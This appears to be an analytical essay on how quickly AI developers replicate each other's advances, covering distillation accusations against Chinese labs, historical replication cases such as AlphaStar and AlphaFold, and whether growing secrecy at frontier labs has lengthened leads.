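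On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of breaking the company's terms of service by collecting outputs from its Claude models on a large scale.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the developer was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
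| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of industrial-scale model stealing* reported that none of the three labs had issued a statement in reply. Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June, in a letter that Reuters saw. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the state newspaper Global Times.

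In July an adviser to President Trump accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that K3 had come out only two weeks after Fable 5 went public. Epoch AI dates Fable 5 to 9 June, which would make the gap five weeks, but that would still have left little time to use it. Xian's argument does not rule out distillation from earlier models. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September.

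China's Ministry of Commerce said in July that the American accusations lacked evidence, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). At least one American company has done so openly. Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot lets others download and use K2.5, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit rivals from training on their models' outputs.

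Even if the accusations are all true, it's unclear how much the accused companies gained. In a joint advisory in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), asserted that distillation was the core of AI development at six Chinese companies. Lambert disagrees in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calling the effect on DeepSeek negligible. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1 into the small Qwen models. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. The equivalent training data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, came to 20 billion tokens. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected, and the companies may have used other American models too.

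### Can a follower make up for a tenfold compute gap?

Ho argues that a route helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. If both adopt a method that doubles what they get from their compute, they have the equivalent of 200 and 20 units, and the gap is still tenfold. If distillation then quadruples what the follower gets from its compute, the follower has the equivalent of 80 units, and the gap falls to 2.5-fold.

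He doubts that copying methods favours followers much. The leaders can read DeepSeek's papers just as DeepSeek can read theirs. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be wasteful if they could copy finished recipes. He also doesn't expect followers to invent new methods faster than the leaders. A shortage of compute may push followers to be inventive, as with DeepSeek's latent attention, but the leaders have enough compute to run more experiments.

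Distillation favours the follower. Ho guesses that it makes compute go several times as far, though the evidence is thin. On GPQA Diamond, the distilled Qwen models matched others trained with several times as much compute, and on MATH the saving was far larger. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the data, but distillation was only part of its training process. People preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini, which Ho takes to be distilled, in only 56 per cent of comparisons, a difference of about 42 Elo, although GPT-5-mini is much further behind on some benchmarks. Ho concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap but probably doesn't close it.

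At first sight, the record contradicts him, because the best open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the frontier. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose the compute behind the best models grows fivefold a year, and better methods make it go three times as far each year. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year. A developer with the same methods and a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by

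log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years

or about ten months. A lag of six months corresponds to an effective gap of 15^0.5, or 3.9 times, so the follower must have saved a factor of about 2.6 through distillation or other means. A lag of four months implies a saving of about 4. Both figures fit Ho's guess. On private benchmarks, where the lag is eight to ten months, the implied saving almost disappears. The growth rates are only approximate, and the compute gap differs from company to company, but a short and fairly steady lag is about what his argument would predict.

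Ho's claim that compute matters most fits some companies badly. In September 2026 Moonshot was roughly level with Google, xAI and Meta, which have far more compute. Ho notes that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. A follower with good methods can catch a company that has more compute but uses it poorly. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were still well ahead of all four.

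### Matching scores without the method

A follower can train a model on the outputs of a leader's model and match its scores without learning how the leader's model was made. The outputs show what a good answer looks like, but they don't contain the training problems, the software or the failed experiments. When the leader improves its model, the follower has to collect new outputs. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to collect its models' outputs, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

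The leaders now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, which distillation can help a follower start. A model that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from it, but a few good examples from a teacher model may raise its success rate above zero. After that, the follower needs its own problems, programs to check answers, and compute. Lambert points out that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's own attempts, which another model's attempts cannot replace. His later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, adds that distillation matters less as the reinforcement learning stage grows, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

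In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) expects that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. They could pay experts to write training examples, as American companies do, or train models without such examples, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation because it is much cheaper than paying people.

A distilled model sometimes surpasses the model it was distilled from. Lambert cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model for a time and which he thinks owed much to distillation from Opus. But Anthropic had its own data and training methods to add. To take the lead, a follower that distils a rival's model also needs something the rival lacks, such as a better algorithm, better training problems or more compute.

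## Which AI breakthroughs were replicated slowly or not at all?

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system that controls all five players on a team, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. More than seven years later, no other developer has published a system that can do this. Rivals matched the best-known language models much sooner, although an open equivalent of GPT-3 still took 23 months. A long delay may mean only that nobody tried to copy the result, not that copying was hard. In one case, researchers still dispute whether the original result was as good as reported.

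### AlphaStar

In the strategy game StarCraft II, each player can command hundreds of units in real time and sees only part of the map. DeepMind presented AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the game, in January 2019. Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar*, describe it as the first such system to beat a professional. That October DeepMind published a stronger version, which ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players with each of the game's three races.

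AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), this alone took it to gold level, a middling rank. The rest of its skill came from reinforcement learning in a "league". StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program that practises only against its latest version may lose its ability to beat older ones. DeepMind therefore trained 12 agents together. Three main agents, one for each race, were trained to beat everyone in the league, and nine "exploiters" were trained to find weaknesses in the others. Copies of earlier agents stayed in the league as opponents.

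DeepMind described all this in detail but did not release the trained agents or the full training code. Rivals did have data, because *StarCraft II* (2017) had already introduced a public set of human replays and the tools for connecting a program to the game.

Computing was a larger obstacle. Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days. At a price of $8 an hour, *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the cost of repeating the run at

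12 × 32 × 44 × 24 × $8 ≈ $3.2 million

before any tuning. But Google charged that price for a unit of four chips. If DeepMind was counting single chips, the cost falls to about $0.8 million.

The Chinese company Tencent came closest to a replication, about a year after DeepMind's October paper. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a league that ran for 57 days on 144 GPUs, or about 8,200 GPU-days, compared with 16,900 TPU-days for AlphaStar. The program lost only one game to players ranked Grandmaster, the top rank, and beat one of the top 50 players four games to one. However, it played only one race, against opponents of the same race, and faced just two Grandmasters, who had to connect remotely. The one who won a game thought the program was bad at multitasking.

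In December 2020 another team reported that its StarCraft Commander, which also specialised in one race, had beaten Grandmasters and professionals with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computing. In October 2021, *Leveraging Transformers for StarCraft Macromanagement Prediction* still called AlphaStar the most successful system for the game. So rivals reached roughly AlphaStar's level with one race within 14 months, but had not matched its full range.

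### OpenAI Five

OpenAI described its Dota 2 system in a December 2019 paper but did not release the trained system. Training took ten months and about 6.7 × 10^22 operations, roughly a fifth of what GPT-3 needed. Any company that could afford to replicate GPT-3 could also have afforded to train a system like this.

A second attempt would also have taken less time and computing than the first. OpenAI had changed the program repeatedly during those ten months, so it trained a new system from scratch with the final settings to see how much computing that would require. The new run took two months and a fifth of the computing, and the new system beat the original in 98 per cent of games. An outsider would have had to rebuild the software first, but would have avoided many of the experiments OpenAI abandoned.

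Tencent built a comparable system for Honor of Kings, a five-a-side game of the same type that it publishes. In early 2020 the system won 40 of 42 matches against professionals. It could play 40 characters, whereas OpenAI Five was limited to 17. Honor of Kings is simpler in some respects, so this is not a replication. It does suggest that a rival with a commercial reason could get similar results within about a year, but nobody had such a reason to beat Dota 2 champions again.

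### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It compares the protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network builds a table of these relationships between pairs of positions and turns it into three-dimensional coordinates.

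At an international protein structure prediction contest in November 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, comparable to laboratory measurements for many proteins. DeepMind gave a conference talk but did not publish the full method until the following July. By then, a group at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, an academic system that Epoch AI credits with coming close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but more accurate than every other system entered in the contest.

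DeepMind published its AlphaFold 2 paper on 15 July 2021 and released the code and parameters needed to run the program, but not the training code. Researchers who wanted to retrain the program for a new purpose therefore had to write their own training code. They also needed the comparisons between related proteins that DeepMind had computed for training, which take a great deal of processor time to reproduce.

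In June 2022, the OpenFold project released a version of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 that it had trained from scratch and that was about as accurate as the original. This was 19 months after the CASP14 protein-structure prediction contest and 11 months after DeepMind's paper. Most biologists had little reason to hurry the project along, because they could already run DeepMind's own model.

### AlphaFold 3

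AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. DeepMind published it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps) but no working code. Outsiders could use a website that limited daily use and the choice of molecules. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. In November DeepMind released the code and offered the parameters to academics who applied for them.

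Drug companies wanted a version they could use commercially, and several groups set out to build one. The American startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 after four months, and MIT researchers released Boltz-1 after six, with training code and a licence that permits commercial use.

The table shows the percentage of predictions counted as correct in each test. The Chai-1 comparison comes from the model's developer. FoldBench, an independent benchmark from 2025, compared AlphaFold 3 with four of its early successors.

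| Test | AlphaFold 3 | Best successor tested |
|---|---|---|
| PoseBusters, small molecules bound to proteins | 76% | 77% (Chai-1) |
| FoldBench, small molecules bound to proteins | 65% | 55% (Boltz-1) |
| FoldBench, antibodies bound to their targets | 48% | 34% (Protenix) |

AlphaFold 3's lead lasted four months by the first measure and more than a year by the other two. In February 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance reported that a new version of its model Protenix outperformed AlphaFold 3 with training data from the same period and a similar model size. If that is correct, rivals took 21 months to match AlphaFold 3's overall accuracy. As with language models, they caught up on one widely used benchmark well before they caught up elsewhere.

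### Google's chip-placement system

A computer chip contains large blocks of memory and millions of smaller components. In June 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the large blocks in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human engineers. The program places one block at a time, and a conventional method then positions the smaller components. Finally it receives a reward for the whole layout:

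reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

λ and γ set how much crowded wiring and crowded components count against the layout. These measures of the layout are quick to calculate and stand in for speed and power consumption, which are what engineers ultimately care about. Google trained the program on a collection of chip designs before applying it to a new one, so it didn't have to learn what makes a good layout from scratch.

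Google released code for its chip-layout method in January 2022, but not its confidential chip designs. A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, reconstructed the missing parts and tested the method on public designs. In March 2023 the team reported that a commercial program usually did better, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. A group inside Google had earlier reached similarly critical conclusions.

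Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that Kahng's team had not tested their method as published. By their account, the team:

- skipped the initial training on other chip designs
- used a twentieth as many processes to generate practice layouts, and half as many GPUs
- stopped training before the program had finished improving
- used designs for older generations of chips

The first objection is serious, since the original paper presents learning from earlier designs as a main advantage of the method. But when Kahng's team ran its tests, Google had released neither a pre-trained model nor the designs needed to make an equivalent one. In September 2024, after an investigation, *Nature* let the paper stand with an addendum. Google released a pre-trained model at about that time, and says it has used the method on several generations of its own chips.

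Kahng found that the method did not beat good conventional software under the conditions he tested, but his results don't show how it performs on Google's chips with Google's resources. Outsiders cannot easily judge Google's own use of it without the designs. Rivals may have failed to reproduce the advantage because they lacked important ingredients, or because the advantage over the best alternatives was small, so this case cannot be counted as a long lead.

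### Research mathematics in autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers, produced by an internal model, on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63 per cent of these problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly 9 per cent of them.

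One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out zeros in a strip of any fixed width.

Anyone could use the theorems at once, and within weeks *Some applications of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to class groups* (2026) used the zeta result to prove new bounds in number theory. The ability to produce such theorems is much harder to copy. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it released ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to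 one agent. A rival can therefore learn that elaborate teams of agents were mostly unnecessary, but not how to train the model.

Anthropic and Google nevertheless produced major results within two months.

| Developer | Result | Date | Days after OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it | 20 November | 45 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem | 23 November | 48 |
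| Google | Six papers, including faster provable methods of factoring | 25 November | 50 |
| Anthropic | A counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem | 2 December | 57 |
| Google | The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture for the prime 5 | 2–3 December | 57–58 |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes well beyond OpenAI's theorem about the same function. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge developed the proof with Anthropic's Claude over roughly six weeks. They would therefore have started around the time of OpenAI's release. The release may have encouraged them, but the dates alone cannot establish that.

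The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP give a more direct comparison. Both show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Anthropic published first and OpenAI a few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. For a table with *n* rows, the number of steps needed grows at least as fast as

- e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) in Anthropic's proof
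- e^(c(log n)^(5/4)) in OpenAI's proof

where *c* is a positive constant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks the techniques look similar. OpenAI's bound is the weaker of the two, which would be odd if OpenAI had simply reworked the published proof, so the companies probably arrived at the result independently. On this problem, at least, they were practically level.

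Google's system, Cogentic, worked from the problem statements alone in its six November papers, according to *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026). The December result partly answers a question from 1984. In some number systems, numbers can be factorised into primes in more than one way, and Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often certain forms of this occur. Mathematicians had settled the case of the prime 3 in 1971, and *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (凤凰网, 2026) describes 55 years without progress to the next prime, 5. Google used an internal version of Gemini 4 and had one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he and DeepMind posted the proof on 2 and 3 December.

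Anthropic and Google have produced results as difficult as OpenAI's October work, but neither has released anything like 372 results at once. Their models may not produce such results as reliably or cheaply as OpenAI's model can.

### Can open-weight models do research mathematics?

No open-weight model has shown comparable results. In October, First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known but unpublished solutions. Each system had 24 hours, and thirty experts graded the answers.

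| System | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, software built around OpenAI's models | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 | $36 |
| A system built on the open-weight Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

The reviewers judged the Kimi system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. That puts it more than nine months behind, about twice the lag that Epoch AI measured on general benchmarks in May. Extra computing power at the time of use did not make up for the weaker model. However, the test covered only ten problems, and the software around Kimi K3 may partly explain the result. The test also came before Moonshot released the improved K3.1 Pro.

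Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, helped write another test, TCSExam, which covers theoretical computer science. As of early November, none of the models tested could solve an open conjecture independently, according to 凤凰网's *姚期智杨植麟联手，让数学家松了一口气* (2026). Later that month, Aaronson reported that three researchers had used GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public, to find a long-sought algorithm for connecting the points of a network at the lowest cost. The researchers credited the main ideas entirely to the model. This level of ability is reaching users faster through OpenAI's own products than through open-weight models.

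Followers have done better at competition problems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote got the first perfect score by any AI, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). The questions differ each year, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Olympiad problems have known answers and many past papers to train on, whereas an open research problem may require a long argument of a kind that appears nowhere in the training data.

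Open-weight models usually trail by more than two months, so going two months without an open-weight equivalent would be normal. First Proof's results are better evidence that this lead could last.

### What caused the delays?

| Case | Closest outside result | Time | Likely main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | None in Dota 2 | Over 7 years so far | Lack of interest |
| AlphaStar | Similar level with one race | 13 months | Compute, later lack of interest |
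| AlphaFold 2 | Close, then equal | 7 and 19 months | Missing details and data |
| AlphaFold 3 | Equal on one test, then reportedly better overall | 4 and 21 months | Missing code, compute |
| Chip placement | Worse than conventional software | 21 months | Missing details and data, or a result that does not hold up |
| Research mathematics | Comparable results from Anthropic and Google, none from open-weight models | 6 to 8 weeks | For open-weight models, probably compute and undisclosed training methods |

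These causes overlap, but what happens after conditions change can help separate them. If missing details are the problem, publishing them should help quickly, as it did when DeepMind released AlphaZero's settings and Leela's developers adopted them within days. If compute is the problem, replications should appear as chips get cheaper or someone finds a more efficient method, as happened with KataGo.

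Lack of interest is harder to detect because it leaves no failed attempts. Tencent's work on Honor of Kings is useful evidence because the company could profit from a similar system. By contrast, open projects have long tried to match the commercial optimisation solvers, so the gap between them must be largely due to difficulty.

When a result is doubtful, a failed replication counts against it only if the replicators had what they needed to do the work properly. The less a developer discloses, the harder it is to tell whether its lead is real or exaggerated.

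### Why famous replications look fast

The lack of a replication is little evidence that an advance is hard to copy if nobody tried. The seven years since OpenAI Five reflect rivals' interest in replicating it rather than their ability to do so. Counting such cases as long leads would overstate how hard replication is, but leaving them out would bias the estimate toward easy replication.

Suppose developers publish ten advances, and somebody checks on them two years later. Rivals have replicated four, after 4, 6, 7 and 11 months. They tried and failed to replicate two more, and never attempted the other four. The successful replications took seven months on average. The median for all six attempts, including the two failures, is nine months. The median for all ten advances is more than 24 months, because six of them still have no replica.

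The nine-month figure is the best of the three for judging how hard copying is, but it is probably still too low, because developers tend to copy advances they think they can manage. The figure for all ten is better for predicting how long a randomly chosen advance will go without a replica, whatever the reason.

Publicity makes the bias worse. RoseTTAFold became famous because a small academic group nearly caught up with DeepMind in months. A group that gives up after two years is less likely to write a paper or get press coverage.

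The cases relevant to lasting advantage are advances that rivals badly wanted to match and had the resources to pursue. These include the commercial optimisation solvers, GPT-4 and o1-preview, but not OpenAI Five. Rivals matched GPT-4 and o1-preview within about a year. A major advance in AI would attract more money and effort than Dota 2 did, so its replication time should be closer to those of the language models, unless it also depended on hundreds of improvements that outsiders could not see.

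## Has secrecy at frontier labs made algorithmic leads longer?

Leading AI developers publish much less about their methods than they did in 2020. If undisclosed details slow rivals down, leads should have grown since then. They show no clear growth, but rivals also gained cheaper ways to catch up during the same period, which may have hidden the effect. Publicly available figures also measure leads from when a developer announces or releases a model, so they leave out any time when outsiders did not know the model existed.

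### What the leading developers stopped publishing

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, lists the number of layers, their width, the batch size and the learning rate for eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Anyone replicating the largest version could read that it had 96 layers and that OpenAI had trained it on 300 billion tokens. Cottier estimates that knowing such settings saves a replicator about 8 per cent of its computing costs, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 20 per cent, because it does not have to search for good values.

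OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives none of these figures for GPT-4, but it does disclose that OpenAI accurately predicted the finished model's error from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Rivals could infer that small training runs can reliably predict the results of large ones, though not how to design them. OpenAI also worried that the launch would make competitors hurry. The forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months and announcing GPT-4 more quietly would reduce this effect. Since then, according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI's documentation has become more fragmented, spread across launch posts, model pages and system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and risks.

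With o1, OpenAI also began to hide the model's full reasoning and show users only a summary. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives "competitive advantage" as one reason. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, which would work only if it did not train the model to make that reasoning presentable. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder, because rivals who collect the model's answers no longer get the full reasoning behind them. Google later switched Gemini 2.5 Pro to summaries too, and VentureBeat reported a backlash from programmers who had used the full reasoning to debug their applications. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries with Claude 4.

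In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had also made it harder to publish research and now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months (covered in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

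*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, but Anthropic's fell by only 5 and Google's by 6.

These averages are a poor measure of algorithmic secrecy. The 2025 edition changed many of the indicators and added companies, and part of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies to submit their own reports. Many indicators also cover information that would not help a rival, such as usage policies. Companies that stopped disclosing specific information are clearer evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

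### Open weights without the full recipe

While American developers were becoming more secretive, Chinese developers published weights and methods, including DeepSeek's latent attention and its recipe for R1. But most open-weight developers have never published everything a rival would need. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open models against 24 requirements, all about pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). The 27 models whose developers released little beyond the weights met 5.2 requirements on average, and none met more than 10 or came with its training code.

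Disclosure has also declined within some families of open models. DeepSeek's first three entries met six requirements each, and the next three met five, four and three. Meta's Llama fell from ten to six, then rose to eight. Across 24 pairs of successive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Some of the declines may reflect hasty documentation, because Islam and Zaman credited a model with earlier disclosures only if its developer explicitly said they still applied. They also excluded reinforcement learning, the subject of DeepSeek's most influential paper.

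A few companies have stopped releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. Meta, whose Llama models had been the leading open-weight models, offered Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026. But Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all released the weights of their leading models in 2026.

### How fast secrets leaked in older industries

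In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms, the first systematic study of how quickly different kinds of technological information reach rivals. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what the new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

Mansfield's figures measure how long rivals took to get the information, and they would still have had to build the product. AI developers have sometimes done both in less time, as DeepSeek did with o1-preview.

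In the 1980s, research executives from more than a hundred manufacturing industries generally rated a head start as better protection than secrecy for new products. Secrecy worked better for production processes than for products, because a rival can buy a product and take it apart but rarely sees inside the factory. Similarly, rivals can test a closed AI model's answers as soon as it is on sale, but its training recipe stays inside the company.

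Even knowledge of processes spreads to rivals through people. Von Hippel points out in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) that much specialised know-how never appears in print, so an engineer who needs it must either develop it or ask somebody who has it, often someone who works for a competitor.

Putting a rival's knowledge to use takes longer than hearing about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how quickly ideas spread by the most common delay between publication and citation by others. Between firms, this lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's partly because they include the time the citing firm needed for its own research. Because the work was published, they also show that ideas can spread slowly even without secrecy.

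### Have leads grown as disclosure fell?

The table compares four OpenAI models. The figure for GPT-5 is calculated from Epoch AI's scores and dates, and covers the period up to Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | What OpenAI disclosed about its training | Months until a rival first matched it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Design, process and settings | 7, or 12 until a rival announced a similar model |
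| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Very little | 12 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | The general approach | 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Very little | 3 |

GPT-5's lead was the shortest, though it should have been among the longest if secrecy were the main influence on how long leads last. Studies also disagree about whether open-weight models' lag has grown or shrunk since DeepSeek-R1.

This comparison can rule out a very large effect of secrecy, but not one of a few months, because several other influences changed at the same time:

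- **Compute.** GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as many operations to train as GPT-3, so rivals would have needed longer to match it even with a full description. Reasoning training was cheap by comparison, which may explain o1-preview's short lead better than OpenAI's hints do.
- **Distillation.** Rivals could learn little from GPT-3's outputs about how to build a better model. By 2025 they could train on a leading model's worked solutions. If secrecy added three months to a lead and distillation removed four, the measured lead would shrink by a month, and secrecy would appear to have done nothing.
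- **Release dates.** OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months after training it. If it had released the model immediately, its public lead would have been up to seven months longer, although rivals would have been no slower at copying.
- **Competition.** Companies have more reason to hide their methods when rivals are close behind. Short leads may therefore have caused some of the secrecy, which would make secrecy look less effective than it is.

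Some of these problems don't arise when a developer withholds details and releases them later, because only the disclosure changes. Leela's developers could use AlphaZero's settings immediately, whereas Meta and Mistral were slow to pass o1-preview even with DeepSeek's recipe available. Details seem to matter most to a rival that is already trying to build the same thing and lacks the computing power to find them by experiment. The largest laboratories can usually run these experiments themselves.

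### Advances that nobody outside knows about

Hiding the existence of an advance may delay well-equipped rivals more than hiding its details. Cottier roughly guesses that not having GPT-3's training code delayed Meta by about two weeks, whereas knowing that GPT-3 existed saved Google and DeepMind about six months.

Public measurements start at an announcement or release, so they don't capture this kind of secrecy. A few documented cases indicate how long developers have models before outsiders can use them.

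| Model | The developer had it by | Outsiders could use it from | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024 | June 2024, or October for the updated version | 2 to 9 |
| o3 | December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | April 2026, for selected partners | 1 to 2 |

The wide range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in January 2025 that the company had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier but did not say which version he meant. The starting points also differ. For Mythos Preview, the count begins on 24 February, when Anthropic first made an early version available to its staff. For o3, it begins when OpenAI announced the model, so rivals knew about it for the whole four months.

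A delay of two to seven months therefore seems typical, but this estimate rests on only four cases, all involving models that outsiders eventually heard about. A company could have kept a model secret for much longer without appearing in the table. The law may not reveal such models either. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined AI regulations enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that some cover only models offered to outsiders, while others have broad and unclear exemptions for research.

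These delays do not simply add to the leads in public data, because followers also hold their models for a while before release. The relation is

real lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

GPT-4's public lead over Claude 3 Opus was 12 months, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. If Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus for two months before release, the real lead was 17 months. If both companies had waited seven months, the real lead would have been 12 months, the same as the public one. The public lead therefore understates the real one only when the leader waits longer than the follower. This may well be the case for the open-weight lag, since a company trying to catch up has good reason to release quickly. If leaders wait four months and followers wait one, a public lag of four months means a real lag of seven.

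### Does restricted access prevent imitation?

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a consortium of technology companies because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted defenders to use the model first. But the restriction also protects Anthropic's lead, because it prevents most rivals from collecting the model's outputs.

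Anthropic has since routinely restricted the release of its most capable models. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that only small groups of vetted organisations received Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic also extended the original programme to about 150 more. American export controls also forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time, and it restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved this. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists similar government interventions affecting Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

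So far there is little sign that restricting access to a model slows imitation. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks after about five months, a normal lag for open-weight models on hacking tests. This is only one comparison, on one kind of task, and Moonshot could have learned from Anthropic's public models in the meantime.

### Departing staff and accumulated know-how

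One reason to doubt that secrecy works is that researchers often change employer. A six-month embargo on a paper achieves little if one of its authors joins a competitor after two months. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the firm Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

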